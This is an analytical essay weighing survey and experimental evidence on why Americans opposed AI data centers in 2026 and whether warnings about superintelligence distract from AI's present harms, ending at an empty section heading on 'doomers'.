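In an April 2026 web survey, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources a data center uses, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic effects such as higher utility bills. 14% expressed negative views of AI, and 13% raised specific concerns about it. Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI, since one person could be in both groups. He also cites a July Fox News poll in which most voters chose an immediate effect of the buildings as their main reason.

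People give similar reasons when no pollster is present. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers and the 102,328 comments under them. The arguments against data centers fell into four main groups: resource use (42.8%), contested sites and secrecy (34.2%), political opposition (13%), and the accountability of politicians and companies (8%). Hostility to AI didn't form a group of its own. However, under the study's rules, any post that expressed concern about resources counted as opposition to data centers. There was no matching rule for concern about AI, so the method may have slightly inflated the share of complaints about water and power. Reddit users are also not typical Americans.

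Concern about AI ranked higher in a national survey by TrueDot.ai just before the midterms. Lundry reports that 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, while 15% named harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid, and 13% water. OpenAI paid for the survey, which is a reason for some caution, although a company that sells AI has little reason to want harms from AI near the top.

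The reasons opponents give depend on whether the pollster supplies them. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults. In their own words, opponents most often wrote "water", "resources" and "environment". But when the survey asked how far each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced them, close to 80% of opponents said that all five had. The same survey could therefore support a headline saying that hardly any opponents think about AI, or one saying that most of them do.

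People easily agree that something influenced them if a pollster suggests it. TrueDot tested this by splitting its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% ended up saying they had. The true share of opponents who care about AI is therefore probably well below 80%, though it could be above 27%.

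People may be wrong about why they hold an opinion, even when they answer sincerely and in their own words. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by talking about quality, and none of them mentioned position. Opponents of data centers could similarly feel uneasy for one reason and give another that they have heard, such as water use. But the experiment can't show whether their underlying reason is fear of AI or dislike of large gray buildings.

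Researchers can avoid this problem by checking which beliefs go with opposition instead of asking people for reasons. In Ansolabehere's survey, people who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That gap shrank by about half once he controlled for their beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Beliefs about the community's quality of life predicted support best, nearly three times as strongly as any other belief. But saying a data center "would make life here worse" is close to saying "I don't want it", so that belief could easily be a result of opposition rather than a cause.

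Gallup's figures also suggest that energy bills matter less than people say. Among adults who worried about whether energy is affordable and available, 73% opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who didn't worry. The gap was much larger for the environment, where 78% of adults who worried were opposed, compared with 52% of those who didn't.

### A steady view of AI and a rising opposition

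Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys between the spring and summer of 2026, but views of AI hardly changed. The share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 68% both times.

A steady attitude can explain why opposition is high but can't by itself explain why it rose. Suppose that opposition depends on people's view of AI, A, and on everything else, X:

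opposition = bA + cX

Here b is how strongly people's view of AI (A) affects what they think of the building, and c is how strongly everything else (X) does. If b is large, AI could account for much of the opposition at any one time. But if A and b both stay the same, the whole rise in opposition has to come from cX.

The AI explanation could still hold if b changed. Suppose 39% of adults dislike AI throughout and have no other objection to a data center. In March a fifth of them connect data centers with AI, so about 8% of adults oppose one for that reason. By July half of them have made the connection, and the figure is about 20%. Opposition has risen by 12 points without anyone changing their mind about AI. Protests and news coverage could well have led people to make this connection. But the example overstates the effect, because many of the people who dislike AI must already have been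 among the 49% who opposed data centers in the spring. A change in b probably explains at most part of the rise.

Pessimism about AI also can't explain all the opposition Annenberg found. In the summer, 61% of adults opposed a local data center and 39% expected AI to be bad for the country. Even if all of that 39% opposed a data center, another 22% of adults, more than a third of all opponents, opposed one without expecting AI to be bad for the country.

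The comparison between AI users and non-users is still stronger evidence against the AI explanation. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users. If opposition to data centers followed views of AI, heavy users should have been far less opposed than non-users, but 60% of them were opposed, compared with 64% of non-users. Young people tend to use AI more, and adults under 30 were the most opposed age group, at 70%, so age may hide some of the effect of people's views of AI, though it is unlikely to hide most of it.

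Beliefs about the buildings did change during the same year. The Pew Research Center asked about them in January and again in a survey of 10,548 adults that ended in August. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) describes the August survey.

| Share who say data centers are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
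| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| The area's tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

The building explanation predicts this, but it is a little hard to square with the last row, on tax revenue. Tax revenue is one of the main reasons small towns want data centers, and little seems to have happened between January and August to suggest that they reduce it. Some people probably came to dislike data centers and then rated them worse on everything. Pew also found in January that people who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* reports that 67% of them said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. News coverage may have persuaded them, or people who were already angry may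 have read more of it.

### Comparing a data center with other buildings

Researchers can also ask whether people would object to a different large building. The University of Virginia's institute recruited 809 adults and randomly assigned each of them one facility: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. It asked how they would feel about having it built within 10 miles of their home. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that warehouses were the most welcome and landfills the least, and that data centers were less welcome than nuclear plants. Gallup's March survey had also found more opposition to a local data center (71%) than to a local nuclear plant (53%).

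People in the experiment also rated how much each facility would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. The data center was the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. People rated it almost as highly as a nuclear plant for the country, but last for their town. When they wrote down their thoughts, a third of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that group were skeptical. People also rated data center developers as the most willing of the four kinds of builder to break promises and hurt a community to get ahead.

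The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concluded that people who evaluate data centers "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Its experiment doesn't establish this. Random assignment makes the groups of people alike, but the facilities still differ in many ways besides AI. For example, a data center uses far more electricity than a warehouse and employs far fewer people. Cole's own results indicate that whether people would accept a facility depended largely on the benefits they expected for the town, which fits a reaction to the building rather than to AI. Each group also had only around 200 people, so a difference of less than about ten percentage points between two facilities could be due to chance.

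Cole argues that warehouses remind people of Amazon, while data centers remind them of AI. Both are associated with big technology companies, but only data centers are unpopular, so she sees AI as the new villain. Masley argues that the popularity of Amazon's warehouses shows people aren't striking back at technology companies. Neither can rule out the simpler possibility that people like warehouses because they provide jobs.

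A better test would give all respondents the same description of a building, including its size, jobs, water use and power use, and tell only half of them that it was for AI. Masley found polling that comes fairly close to this. An AI data center was less popular than a traditional one, which suggests that AI puts some people off. But the traditional data center was also much less popular than other kinds of building. Masley also points out that people may assume, correctly, that AI data centers are bigger.

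Data centers haven't always ranked this low. In Ansolabehere's November 2025 survey, they scored 0.51, below car factories at 0.57 and warehouses at 0.61 but well above petrochemical plants at 0.37. He thought Americans were judging them like any other big industrial project. Less than a year later, a column in the Washington Examiner cited Heatmap polling in which a coal plant was more welcome than an AI data center. A data center doesn't emit more than a coal plant, so people can't be ranking the two by accurate estimates of local harm. They might be ranking them by the harm they believe each one does, by jobs, or by how familiar each one is.

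### Opponents who don't live near one

In Milltown's survey, only 8% of the people who opposed data centers said they knew of one near their home. This is one of the most repeated statistics in favor of the explanation that opposition to data centers is a proxy for opposition to AI. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, a project that monitors local opposition, said in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) that many opponents now see data centers as "the embodiment of AI" and that "what they oppose is AI".

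The 8% doesn't support that conclusion, because 8% of *all* respondents knew of a data center near their home, so opponents were no less likely than anyone else to know of one nearby. Bove's headline also changed "know of one" to "actually live near one". According to Pew, about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so many of them evidently don't know it. People can also oppose a data center near their home without already living near one.

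Pew found that people who live near data centers and people who don't have similar views of them. Neighbors should be more negative than other people if living near a data center is as bad as opponents fear, and less negative if the fears are baseless. The lack of a difference suggests that people form their opinions more from news, politics and conversation than from experience. Opposition could therefore come from concern about AI or from distrust, but it could also come from people believing what they read about data centers' water use. Most existing data centers are in urban areas and are much smaller than the ones now under construction, so their neighbors may not have learned much about what living near a gigawatt campus would be like.

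Milltown's question about a moratorium is better evidence that the concern goes beyond people's own neighborhoods. Forty-nine percent of respondents favored one, but only 34% opposed a data center near home, so at least 15% wanted a pause without objecting to a data center nearby. They could be worried about AI or want companies to answer questions about costs first.

### Distrust of companies and officials

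Third Way, a center-left think tank, questioned 100 swing voters in an online focus group on June 2, 2026. *What’s in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) concluded that opposition has less to do with AI than with "anger and distrust of large corporations and government". A slight majority of the group opposed data centers. Most supporters saw them as a necessary evil and hoped their community would get something in return.

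The group watched the investor Kevin O'Leary tell the commentator Tucker Carlson that a planned campus in Utah would create 2,000 permanent jobs. Carlson doubted that this justified what AI would do to other workers. Participants overwhelmingly sided with Carlson, including liberals who said they rarely agreed with him. A clip of Sam Altman testifying to Congress also failed to persuade most of them. One said, "He's the CEO of Chat, he's selling his own medicine."

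Sagatelova and Becker call these findings directional. The group was small, and showing people an argument between a rich investor and a skeptical interviewer encourages them to talk about trust. Carlson's point was also partly about AI and jobs, so agreement with him could reflect distrust, dislike of AI, or both.

An earlier Third Way poll is more informative. It asked about data centers that would use no water and add nothing to other customers' electricity costs, and 43% supported building them in their state while 41% were opposed. A simple version of the building explanation predicts much more support, because the question removes two of the most common complaints. But people could still object to noise, land use, traffic or AI. Some also probably didn't believe the promises about water and electricity costs, even when told to assume them, as the distrust explanation predicts.

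Masley's main evidence against distrust is that Americans like most of the companies involved. Only 5% strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The figure for Meta is 22%, but Facebook's supporters still outnumber its critics by 13 points. This is a good argument against the idea that people oppose data centers to punish technology companies, but a weaker one against distrust, because someone can enjoy Google Maps and still doubt Google's promises about her well water. Many residents also deal with a developer they have never heard of. The Virginia experiment measured views of developers' honesty more directly, and the results were poor.

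In TrueDot's survey before the midterms, 28% of voters said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. People also want guarantees that don't depend on trust. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports strong support in ITIF's poll for making developers pay their full costs and for giving residents a binding vote.

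The November 3 ballot results fit less well with the idea that people are angry mainly about being ignored. Lundry counted 47 local measures, a few more than Trapnell did, and sorted them by type. The side that wanted to restrict data centers averaged 81% on advisory questions about whether voters wanted data centers in their area, and 79% on specific projects. It averaged only 51% on measures that changed procedures without naming data centers, such as by requiring a public vote on large developments. If being ignored were the main complaint, those measures should have done much better. But there were only five of them, and some voters may not have realized they had anything to do with data centers.

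Another survey result suggests that many opponents see a data center as a local burden. The University of Virginia's institute asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% would accept only more than $1 million. Someone who expected AI to ruin the world would be unlikely to accept $10,000, unless they thought that one building made no difference. But naming a price in a survey is easier than accepting a real offer, and Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) gave a more pessimistic view of such payments in November.

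### Other countries

Most of this polling is American, and Americans may be unusual. ITIF says a global survey by Public First earlier in 2026 found much less support for data centers in the United States than elsewhere. Views of AI differ between countries, but so do electricity prices, planning laws and the number of new projects, so the gap isn't evidence for any one explanation.

Older disputes are more revealing because some took place before most people had used a chatbot. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 23,000 people, approved a Meta data center that would have been the country's largest. A local party that opposed it won the most seats in the March 2022 election, and Meta abandoned the project that summer, before ChatGPT's release in November. Residents of Cerrillos, Chile, began campaigning against a Google data center in 2019, mainly over water. Koyama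 and colleagues recount that the researcher Julia Rone identified nine major topics of concern after studying 111 Dutch regional newspaper articles and interviewing politicians and activists.

People can therefore campaign successfully against a data center even when fear of AI plays no part. These cases don't show that AI is irrelevant to the larger American backlash of 2026. Distrust may still have contributed to the opposition in both cases, since the projects belonged to famous American companies.

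### Should we believe what opponents say?

Masley and Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer on AI, have looked at much of this evidence and disagree about opponents' motives. Neither thinks existential risk is a main cause of the opposition, though both worry about the dangers of advanced AI and might like to find that the public shares their concern.

Masley thinks people oppose data centers for the reasons they give. He argues that for years news organizations ran stories about the enormous quantities of water and power that data centers use, often without comparisons to help readers judge the amounts. People reasonably concluded that data centers were bad for towns, and then companies proposed to build one in theirs. He is suspicious of commentators who find a hidden motive, because each finds one that matches their own politics. He also thinks it is more respectful to listen to voters' reasons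 and argue with them than to tell voters what they secretly mean. Masley admits that this conclusion is convenient for him, because he has spent a lot of time disputing claims about data centers and water.

Mowshowitz thinks people often don't know why they oppose data centers. He says they dislike AI, big technology companies, big money and new construction, and a data center combines all of these while offering few jobs. He thinks someone who already wants to say no will use whatever objection is available, so he expects correcting claims about water to shift opinion by only a few percentage points. He attributes the rapid rise in opposition to people following one another as it became more visible and respectable, and to AI's growing presence in daily life and at work.

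His most interesting evidence is that people object to new transmission lines nearly as much as to new coal plants, although only the coal plants pollute the air. He concludes that part of the opposition to data centers is opposition to building anything. He may be underrating the objections to transmission lines, which can spoil a view and cross land whose owners don't want to sell. His comparison also weakens the AI explanation, because power lines were unpopular long before AI. But a general dislike of construction can't explain why warehouses and car factories are fairly popular.

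In *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, Garimella (2026) says he thinks people oppose data centers partly because they can, a reason both accounts tend to miss. He argues that for the first time in twenty years, ordinary people control something big technology companies need, namely land, zoning and permits. A person may have had the same doubts about AI since 2023 but only recently learned that her town council could act on some of them. A survey would then show no change in her opinion of AI, even as her opposition to data centers rose.

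Masley better explains the rise in opposition, because beliefs about the buildings worsened while views of AI didn't change. Mowshowitz is right that the reasons people give aren't necessarily what caused their opposition, and the falling ratings for tax revenue are a good example of people adding reasons to a decision they have already made. But he needs evidence for the particular hidden causes he names. The best available test of whether AI is one of them is the comparison between heavy AI users and everyone else, and it contradicts him. His case is stronger for distrust, which would make people doubt a correction about water even if water was their real concern.

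## Do warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

The best experiments suggest that these warnings don't make people care less about present harms. It is harder to tell whether they have diverted money, legislative attention or news coverage, but by most counts present harms get far more attention than extinction. Companies may still have selfish reasons to talk about distant dangers. Local opponents of data centers mostly talk about water and bills, so the warnings haven't pushed those complaints out of the debate.

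### The claim at its strongest

The distraction claim is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI does now. People can hold this view without thinking superintelligence is impossible, because a senator has limited time for AI and a foundation has a fixed budget. Present harms fall on identifiable people, such as a man arrested because of a faulty face match, and officials already know roughly how to reduce them. Nobody has a tested remedy for a superintelligent system that escapes control, so work on face matching may do more good than the same time spent on catastrophe. A focus on catastrophe may also suit companies, because a rule about machines that don't exist yet adds nothing to their costs this year.

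The argument that warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from present harms combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who hear about human extinction care less about today's harms. The second is that money, laws and news coverage go to the distant risk instead. The third is that companies talk about the distant risk to look responsible or powerful. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, voters might stay just as worried about biased software while their legislature focuses on extinction, and a company might try to distract people and fail.

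### From the open letters to Schneier and Sanders

The claim that these warnings distract from present harms became prominent in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that attention should go to concrete harms instead. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

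The journal *Nature* responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords later warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though one of its committees didn't rule out catastrophe.

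In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders described how political committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI had spent millions on opposite sides of "AI safety" in a New York congressional primary. They wrote that the result of such spending "should not be hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence", and urged organizers to campaign against concentrated corporate wealth and power. They want states to regulate AI, governments to tax AI computation, and the public to have its own AI systems.

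The harms that critics say are being neglected have changed since 2023. Nature's editors and Gebru worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, while Schneier and Sanders worry about who owns the technology and what the owners' money buys. Whether warnings about superintelligence distract people from these harms is a separate question from whether the warnings are exaggerated, since even an accurate warning can distract.

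### What happens when people read about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the main test of the individual version. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

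One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May and June they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

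| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
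| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four hypotheses would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

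Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms rose after people read about extinction, though mostly by amounts that chance could explain. If the reading had distracted people from these harms, the ratings should have fallen. The seventh did fall, by 0.42 points in May, and narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. That is some evidence of distraction, but the June experiment found a small rise on the same question, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. People also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs remained their top concerns even after they had read about extinction.

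Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments tested only the individual version of the claim, and only over a few minutes.

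Reading five headlines in one sitting is a weak substitute for following the news for years. Respondents could also rate every risk as serious, whereas voters and donors have to choose among them. The control group read nothing, so some of the rise in concern might come from reading any alarming story about AI. The fieldwork ended in June 2024, before most of the fights over data centers, so the result may not apply to someone worried about the turbines near her house.

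Two studies from 2026 exposed people to warnings for longer, but neither repeated the test. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. The participants' views of AI changed substantially. The questions covered topics such as loss of control, the replacement of workers and the value of safety testing, but not whether participants had become less concerned about bias or privacy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. The survey covered extinction but not present harms.

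Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to funding, regulation and the public agenda.

### News coverage, hearings and money

Attention to present harms can grow in amount while shrinking as a share. Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles on AI's dangers before the open letters and 200 afterwards, and the number about present harms rose from 90 to 120. Their share would have fallen from 90% to 60%, even though readers saw a third more of them. A critic could fairly cite the smaller share, and a campaigner could fairly cite the increase in articles. Neither comparison shows what newspapers would have printed without the warnings about extinction.

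Existential risks have had a small share of the news coverage of AI's negative effects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles that reported such effects, from outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination, and only 7.2% covered existential risks. A language model sorted the articles and made many mistakes, so small differences between categories mean little, but the gap between existential risks and the other two categories is large.

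Environmental risks, which include the energy and water that AI uses, came last at 1.9%. Someone worried about data centers could therefore complain that existential risks got nearly four times as much coverage. The gap was wider in right-leaning outlets, which covered existential risks in 9.1% of articles and environmental risks in 0.7%, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% in left-leaning outlets. Coverage of existential risks may have displaced environmental coverage in right-leaning outlets, but it is at least as likely that their editors were already less interested in environmental stories.

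Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, looked at changes over time in a much smaller sample of 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI. By October 2023, 31 had warned mainly of short-term risks and 11 of long-term ones, and the number of short-term pieces rose more after ChatGPT's release. No politician or nonprofit representative had written a piece about long-term risk. One of the researchers had co-written a piece in the sample, so a colleague classified it. Its title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", a claim that the team's count does little to support, at least in Sweden.

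Critics have a better case that coverage became vaguer. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles using language associated with danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release, and that unexplained references to "AI risks" became more common. Readers who learn only that AI is dangerous can't tell whether the danger is losing their jobs or human extinction.

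State governments have mostly ignored the possibility of losing control of AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Eleven of the reports discussed discrimination and eight discussed privacy, but none discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human interests. That risk appears in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. Only three reports mentioned environmental harm, and fear of superintelligence cannot explain why the other 15 left it out. The committees generally discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and they listed no risks for agriculture.

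Hopes for AI may distract from present harms more than fears about it do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where many of the witnesses came from technology companies. Sam Altman told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but admitted that current systems couldn't. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned about extinction for years, estimated that AI as capable as people would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach found that senators often repeated such promises without the original caveats, and she argues that the promises made present harms seem justified by the future benefits. Her study is one scholar's interpretation of selected passages, and two of the six hearings were about present problems: the future of journalism and election deepfakes. But most of her examples are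 about the promise of AI and the idea that it can't be stopped. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said that a pause wasn't going to happen, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away.

The limited evidence on funding also goes against the distraction claim. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's research institute. Both grants were larger per year than Ford's 2021 grants to the same groups. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But foundations plan grants months ahead, and these figures stop in 2023. They also don't show whether critics of present harms would have received even more if nobody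 had been talking about extinction.

### Do companies use the distant risk?

Schneier and Sanders argue that Anthropic and OpenAI both profit from "the mystique", the idea that controlling their products is the world's most important challenge. Customers may well conclude that a product dangerous enough to end civilization must also be very good at ordinary work. A company that publicly worries about catastrophe can also seem responsible while it opposes rules on privacy or pollution. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls this "safety-washing" and explains that defining "AI safety" to cover only future catastrophes can make it easier. Under that definition, researchers who study present harms have to justify their work by its effect on those catastrophes, and governments that consult safety experts may leave out people who understand biased software.

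Warning people about your own product is a risky way to sell it. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone gives legislators a reason to regulate his company, and some legislators now want to ban what it is trying to build.

The argument about mystique is also hard to test. Schneier and Sanders read the money against stricter AI rules as marketing by OpenAI's allies, and the money for them as marketing by Anthropic's allies. If support and opposition both count as marketing, no donation could count as evidence of real concern. Better evidence would be a company accepting a rule that cost it a lot of money, or internal documents in which executives discussed using warnings of extinction to change the subject. Even proof of a cynical motive wouldn't show that the tactic had worked on the public or Congress.

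### The argument step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the distraction claim as a formal argument so that they could examine each step. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves.
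- Companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Politicians aim their proposals at future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the first claim. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in AI policy discussions, as they were in other industries where extinction was never discussed. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature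 offline. The same year, Gov. Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain emphasized existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues consider that natural for an international meeting about global problems.

They also doubt the second premise, because concern about one danger can increase concern about another, and rules for today's AI may also reduce future risks. They acknowledge some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe, so work on one problem can take engineers away from the other.

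Their analysis shows that critics haven't proved the distraction claim, but not that it is false. Their first premise sets a higher bar than critics need to meet, since a single effect that distracted people would be enough. The veto is also weaker evidence than it looks, because California's legislators had to debate and pass the bill before Newsom could reject it, and a critic would count that time as part of the distraction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer.

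### A shared cause

Some people think both concerns arise because a few companies can release powerful technology without answering to the public. Without outside testing, a company could sell a biased hiring tool or release a dangerous model, so a law that required independent testing could help with both. Schneier and Sanders use the language of catastrophe themselves when they call the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today".

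*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. If AI-generated falsehoods left voters unable to agree on basic facts, for example, governments would find it harder to respond to a pandemic or to a dangerous AI system. On this view, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on misinformation.

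Corporate power can't explain every harm, though. A public laboratory that answered fully to voters could still lose control of a superintelligent system if nobody knew how to give it the right aims, and a tiny company with no political influence can sell biased software. The remedies can also conflict. People worried about concentrated power may want developers to publish their models so that anyone can run them, but people worried about catastrophe may fear that this would help terrorists build a weapon.

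### When local complaints crowd out larger ones

The distraction claim can also be made about the campaigns over data centers. Schneier and Sanders accept that residents' concerns are legitimate, but they worry that the focus on buildings "obscures the larger impacts of AI on people's lives". They suspect that AI companies may be counting on this, because the companies can lose a significant fraction of their proposals and still build what they need, and would rather argue about construction than about whether AI should replace teachers and doctors. They also say the building boom may not last, because smaller models could increasingly run on people's own phones and computers. A movement organized around buildings would then lose its target, while the companies would keep their influence.

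An AI safety campaigner could similarly complain that local disputes draw attention away from the risk of extinction. A town that wins quieter fans and a cheaper power line has done nothing to stop anyone from losing control of a superintelligent system.

There is little sign that local complaints about data centers have drawn public concern away from AI itself. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI held steady between the spring and summer of 2026, while opposition to local data centers rose. If arguments about water were crowding out concern about AI, that share should have fallen. However, a few months may be too short to detect a change, and the question wasn't about extinction. The data center debate also can't explain why state committees ignored the risk of losing control of AI, since those committees hardly mentioned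 the environment either.

The more plausible loss is legislators' time. A state senator who spends the session on a moratorium has less time to write a law on testing AI models, and a governor who signs the moratorium may feel that she has dealt with AI. Schneier and Sanders offer no direct evidence that companies want this. The lawsuits against Saline Township and Hill County suggest that developers would rather build their data centers than keep legislators distracted.

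## Did alarming talk about AI cause the backlash, or the violence?

Alarming talk about AI probably explains part of the public's dislike of the technology, but little of the sharp rise in opposition to data centers during 2026. Its role in violence is harder to judge, because the debate centers on only two attacks, and early reports named a suspect in just one.

People in government, industry and politics have blamed the opposition on rich donors, "doomers" (a dismissive name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe), China, and the AI companies. If any of these explanations is right, the alarming messages should have come before opposition rose and reached the people who became opponents. If the messages persuaded people because of who delivered them, the opponents should also know who those speakers are.

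### Sacks and the donors

In November 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explained that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of the groups' money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. She says they have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI.

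Some of the money has reached the fight over data centers, through a loan from the Center for AI Safety to Humans First. But the total includes a lot besides publicity. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on her map, has paid for technical safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The timing is a bigger problem for Sacks. These donors had been giving steadily for years when he made the charge, so their funding is a poor explanation for the steep rise in opposition to local data centers in Heatmap's polls between September 2025 and May 2026. A campaign warning about superintelligence should also have made people worry about it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs "rather than existential risk", and the reasons that opponents of data centers give support him.

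Sacks also pointed out that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which published those figures, put Canada at 40%, the Netherlands at 36% and Indonesia at 80%. Donors may have had some influence in Canada and the Netherlands too, but a general difference between rich and fast-growing countries seems at least as likely an explanation.

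### Lehane and the "doomers"

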